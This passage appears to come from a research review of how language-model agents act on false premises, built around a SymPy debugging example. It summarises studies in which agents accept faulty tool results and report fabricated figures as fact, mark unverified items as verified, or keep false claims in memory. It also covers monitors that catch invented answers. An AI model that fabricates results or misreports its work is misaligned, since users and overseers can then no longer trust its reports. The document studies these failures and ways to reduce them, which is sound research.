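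Suppose the SymPy agent gives an 80% probability to the bug being in `radsimp.py`. An edit to the right file still fails the test 70% of the time, because first patches are often incomplete, and an edit to the wrong file always fails. One failed test therefore lowers the probability only from 80% to 74%. Suppose the agent instead reads the calling code in `sqrtdenest.py`, where it finds an apparent fault 90% of the time if that file contains the bug and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Finding one lowers the probability from 80% to 31%. It would take about six failed edits to lower it that far.

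The agent runs the test anyway, but it reads the other file only if it decides to, and it has little reason to while it treats the premise as settled. If it also counts its own first guess as evidence, as in the two-file example, it starts out even more confident.

### Faults that look like success

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted tool faults in 24 multi-step tasks and ran six models on them. The models treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a planted fault, though some of those reports concerned real errors in the environment. After subtracting that 26.8%, the rate for wrong values is about half the rate for explicit errors.

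Many agents that accept a wrong result then base their answer on it. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents in 2,100 runs with planted faults. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent accepted the false premise that the table was complete, added up the rows, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

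| Planted fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Reported failure or gave no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Agents rarely got past the permission error, but they usually didn't invent a result. The 38.3% figure is probably too low for agents that actually received bad data, because the truncation fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired.

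Telling agents to be careful doesn't seem to be enough. In Kraishan's tests, an instruction to check each tool result did not change how often models noticed a fault. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested a prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined". When the software also attached a warning to the suspect result, the prompt cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. Without the warning, the same prompt had no effect. When the prompt did work, it led agents to abstain, which prevents a wrong answer but leaves the task undone.

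The effect of reasoning is less clear. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, removing written reasoning raised the rate of invented answers by 8.3 percentage points. But Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than non-reasoning models from the same families, though they changed their plans more often and recovered about as often.

### How often do false assumptions end a run?

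In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues gradually lengthened tasks to see where agents fail, either by adding necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. For the web and operating-system tests, they started from tasks that GPT-5-mini always solved. Success fell steeply as tasks got longer. On tasks with simulated robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate dropped from 92.6% at the shortest length to 7.4% at the longest, and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 96.3% to 3.7%.

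A language model then sorted 1,995 failures into seven types. One is false assumption, in which the agent treats an unchecked belief about the task or environment as true. For example, an agent counting customer reviews opened a report headed "126 records found", assumed this was the number of reviews, and answered 126. The page had loaded normally, and nothing contradicted the answer.

| Domain | Failures | Planning errors | Other common types | False assumptions |
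|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 582 | 74.9% | Environment 11.3%, memory limits 6.2% | 1.4% for GPT-5-mini, 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Operating system | 1,282 | 36.7% | Misread instructions 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limits 15.1% | At most 4.9% |
| Database | 53 | 79.3% | | 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 78 | 94.9% | | At most 5.1% |

The "at most" figures are what is left after subtracting the other reported failure types. The 7.5% for databases is only four failures. The paper's main text attributes 27.5% of failures to memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions together, but its detailed results imply about 15%.

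These shares are far below the 30.7% that Zhao and colleagues found for false premises in command-line agents, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in labelling. *Task Mirage* classifies an agent's mistaken belief that it is on a different web page as "environment", and its treatment of a silently failed command as successful as "history error accumulation". In both cases the agent has acted on a false premise as defined here. A planning error can also start from a wrong belief.

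Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. They say false assumptions occur in both short and long tasks, but they don't report the share of each failure type at each length. Their results therefore can't show whether false assumptions account for a larger share of failures on long tasks.

### Contrary evidence that agents don't use

A false premise that produces no error message can still leave plenty of evidence against it. In 68 of the 95 failed runs in the multi-agent study, an observation or message contradicted the error before the run ended. Agents acted on that evidence in seven of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For instance, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the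 gyms as verified. The sample includes only failed runs, so agents in general may use such evidence more often.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a similar failure on a question about the fruit in a painting. The agent left bananas off its initial list. Later searches suggested that the painting did include bananas, and the agent even searched for how the pears and bananas were arranged. It then declared that the painting had no bananas and that the question was impossible to answer.

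Agents that keep a written summary instead of their full history can carry a false claim forward in the same way. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent whose memory was a short text that it rewrote after every step. According to this memory, the agent was in the bathroom and a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. When the agent rewrote its memory, it corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot.

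The false claim remained in memory for several more updates, although the agent repeatedly observed the empty pot. The claim then became vague and disappeared, but the memory never recorded that the pot was empty. The location error was corrected but later came back. Choi and colleagues chose this run after seeing it, so it shows only that such errors can happen. But a test that counted the pot claim's disappearance as a withdrawal would have been wrong.

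Choi and colleagues also trained agents with an objective meant to limit this problem. During training, they altered the incoming memory, sometimes by inserting a claim, and penalized large changes in the model's internal representation of the next memory. On unfamiliar science tasks, the average score rose from 45.2 to 48.6. They didn't measure whether false claims disappeared sooner, and a model could also become less sensitive to its memory by ignoring true claims.

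### Planting the premise

When researchers plant a false premise themselves, they know when it entered and can see when the agent drops it. Few have done this with language agents. One case was Serval's altered ledger count, which the model never corrected without help.

*Position* (2026) gave five AI agents a partly false account of how signals from two kinds of particle differ, then had them analyse data. All five rejected the false part once the data contradicted it, but one later defended its choice of measurement with physics that its own data contradicted. Five agents are too few to establish a pattern, but the result suggests that agents may find it easier to reject somebody else's premise than one of their own.

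Measured accuracy also depends on when a model's belief is tested. In *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026), models revise a belief as reports arrive one by one. In three of the four formats for presenting the information, accuracy fell to 20–25% at the third report, which usually either contradicted the belief or offered evidence too weak to justify changing it. Accuracy recovered to 62–81% after the fourth. An agent that had to act after the third report would usually have acted on a wrong belief, even if its final belief would have been right.

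Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, measured how much useless work a planted falsehood can cause. They simulated a settlement with five inhabitants and told each of them about a batch of ore that had never existed. The inhabitants made 837 to 992 futile attempts to act on the claim in each of the six runs where they accepted it, and none in the three runs where they distrusted the source. The simulation refused all 5,455 attempts that reached it and gave a reason each time.

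These inhabitants were fixed programs, not language models, and their decision rules made no use of refusals, so they had no way to stop trying. In a separate test, the programs tried 39 to 42 times per run to use a resource that was already reserved, while a language model in the same position did so only one to three times. Marsden and colleagues didn't give the language model the false claim about the ore. The ore experiment therefore measures the harm done by a false belief that evidence cannot remove. It doesn't test false premises that produce no error message, because every refusal was explicit.

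### Rewarding an agent for checking

An ordinary reward for success also reinforces lucky guesses. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, instead reward an agent for gathering evidence until it has enough to answer. In one of their tasks, an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. After it has lifted two of four cups without finding it, lifting another gets a reward close to zero, and answering gets about −7, even if the guess is right.

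The simulator can calculate this reward because it knows every possible answer and what each action would reveal. At each step, it rules out the answers that conflict with what the agent has observed. If $C$ is the set of answers still possible and $p_0(\theta)$ is the starting probability of answer $\theta$, the evidence gives each answer in $C$ the probability

$$b(\theta) = \frac{p_0(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta' \in C} p_0(\theta')}.$$

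If all four cups were equally likely at first, each of the two remaining cups now has a probability of one half.

Each action then earns a reward according to how it compares with the choices of a teacher that looks ahead using this probability.

Before training, three vision-language models answered 3% to 68% of the time on turns where the evidence was insufficient and their own written belief still listed several possible answers. Training reduced this to between 0.1% and 2.2%. The share of attempts in which they answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51% on one benchmark, from 0.4% to 12% on another, and from 36% to 74% on the third. Training on success alone left the models less accurate on average than before training.

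The trained models did not become consistently better at stating what the evidence showed, and with the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate than before. They had learned to keep looking while they were unsure, which would help little with a premise that the agent is sure about. An answer also ends the task, so the agent never has to withdraw one or undo work based on it. A simulator can list the cups, but developers would find it much harder to list every possible cause of a software bug and the probability of each test result.

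*ANTE* (2026) trains coding agents to forecast whether the checks they run will pass. This could give the SymPy agent a useful signal, because a wrong forecast shows that it believed something false about the code. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a separate model to judge runs for the reward. Before judging a run, this model looks for missing evidence in the finished environment, so a run based on a false premise is less likely to be rewarded just because the screen looks right.

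Software can also prompt an agent, without any training, to look for contrary evidence. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) have an agent search for evidence against an action before taking it. On hard tasks in AppWorld, this raised the success rate by 14.9 percentage points over the best alternative with the model's thinking on, and by 25.2 points with it off. The method mostly helps an agent avoid acting on a false premise rather than recover afterward, but the size of the gain suggests that models can find contrary evidence they don't normally look for.

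### Does the training carry over to new errors?

In Sin and colleagues' work, the habit of gathering evidence carried over to new tasks: two of the three benchmarks were absent from training. *VeriCUA*'s rewards raised the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of four attempts by 3.2 percentage points overall, and by 5.4 points on unseen tasks involving several applications. These results don't measure whether the training carries over to new types of error.

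Searches of arXiv found no experiment that trained a language agent on one type of error and measured its recovery from another. The searches covered papers since June 2025 on planted false premises, rewards for checking, and silent tool failures. None was specifically about transfer between error types, so such an experiment may exist.

The closest evidence is mixed. Tsui found that reasoning examples with almost no mathematics improved self-correction in mathematics. But in ReInBench, agents that had repaired one error did better on later errors of the same type than on errors of other types, though that comparison involved no training.

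PivotOPD shows that training can reach some mistakes that produce no error message, such as picking up a tomato instead of an egg. But the next observation names the tomato, so the agent only has to compare it with the goal. The SymPy agent has to read another file before it can see what is wrong. A student that learned to react to error messages would get none in either case, while one that learned to compare results with its goal might recover from the tomato mistake but still fail on the SymPy bug.

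### The cost of doubting sound work

An agent can also be too ready to give up a premise. Suppose that 5% of its steps rest on a false premise, and that it revises 80% of those steps and 10% of the sound ones. In 1,000 steps, it revises 40 of the 50 mistaken steps and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of its 135 revisions, about 30%, are warranted. If $f$ is the share of steps with a false premise, $q$ the share of those it revises, and $d$ the share of sound steps it revises, the warranted share is

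$$\frac{fq}{fq+(1-f)d}.$$

Catching every false premise would raise the share of revisions that are warranted to only 34%, while halving the rate of unwarranted revisions would raise it to 46%. Sound steps are so much more common than false premises that even if the agent rarely doubts a sound step, those doubts cause most of its revisions.

This is too much doubt if the unwarranted revisions waste more steps than the warranted ones save. If each warranted revision saves 21 steps, the median number that agents in Zhao and colleagues' study wasted repairing the wrong problem, the 40 revisions save 840 steps. The 95 unwarranted ones cancel that saving if each takes about nine steps, for example because the agent deletes good code and has to rewrite it.

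A quick check before each revision can prevent most of the unwarranted ones. If the check is right 90% of the time, the agent makes 36 of the 40 warranted revisions and only about 10 of the 95 unwarranted ones. Nearly 80% of its revisions are then warranted, but it misses four more false premises.

Monitors have the same difficulty. An early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor used a language model to judge whether an agent's final answer was invented. It rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones. The team replaced most of the model's judgement with code that compared the answer with the tool outputs. The final monitor, which also guided the agent during the run, raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%.

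*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) directly tests whether agents make unwarranted revisions. It tells an agent that its correct work is faulty and withholds the evidence that would refute the accusation. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. If it changes the work, a fixed series of later events exposes the damage.

Recovery training could make agents too doubtful if most of its examples begin with a mistake. Suppose that 5% of prefixes contain a mistake in real use, and the agent sees a clue that is four times as likely after a mistake as after sound work. The student will interpret the clue using the proportion of mistakes in its training data:

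| Training prefixes with a mistake | Student's probability of a mistake after the clue |
|---|---|
| 5%, as in real use | 17% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% |

If every training prefix contains a mistake, the student can do perfectly in training by always revising, regardless of the evidence. Mixing in sound trajectories encourages the student to check the evidence before revising. Lauffer and colleagues got good results from mixing corrections with ordinary expert runs, but they didn't measure how often their students abandoned sound work.

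The SCoRe experiments suggest that training only on corrected mistakes doesn't necessarily make a model spoil more right answers, and that adding examples whose first answer was already right doesn't necessarily teach it to change only wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues' model didn't spoil more right answers after the first kind of training, and after the second it learned to leave even its wrong answers alone.

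Sound examples are therefore most useful if they also give the student a reason for doubt. For example, the SymPy bug really would be in `radsimp.py`, but the test would fail because the patch was incomplete. The expert would read the calling code, find nothing wrong, and go back to finish the patch. Without such examples, a student could learn that a failed test always means it edited the wrong file.
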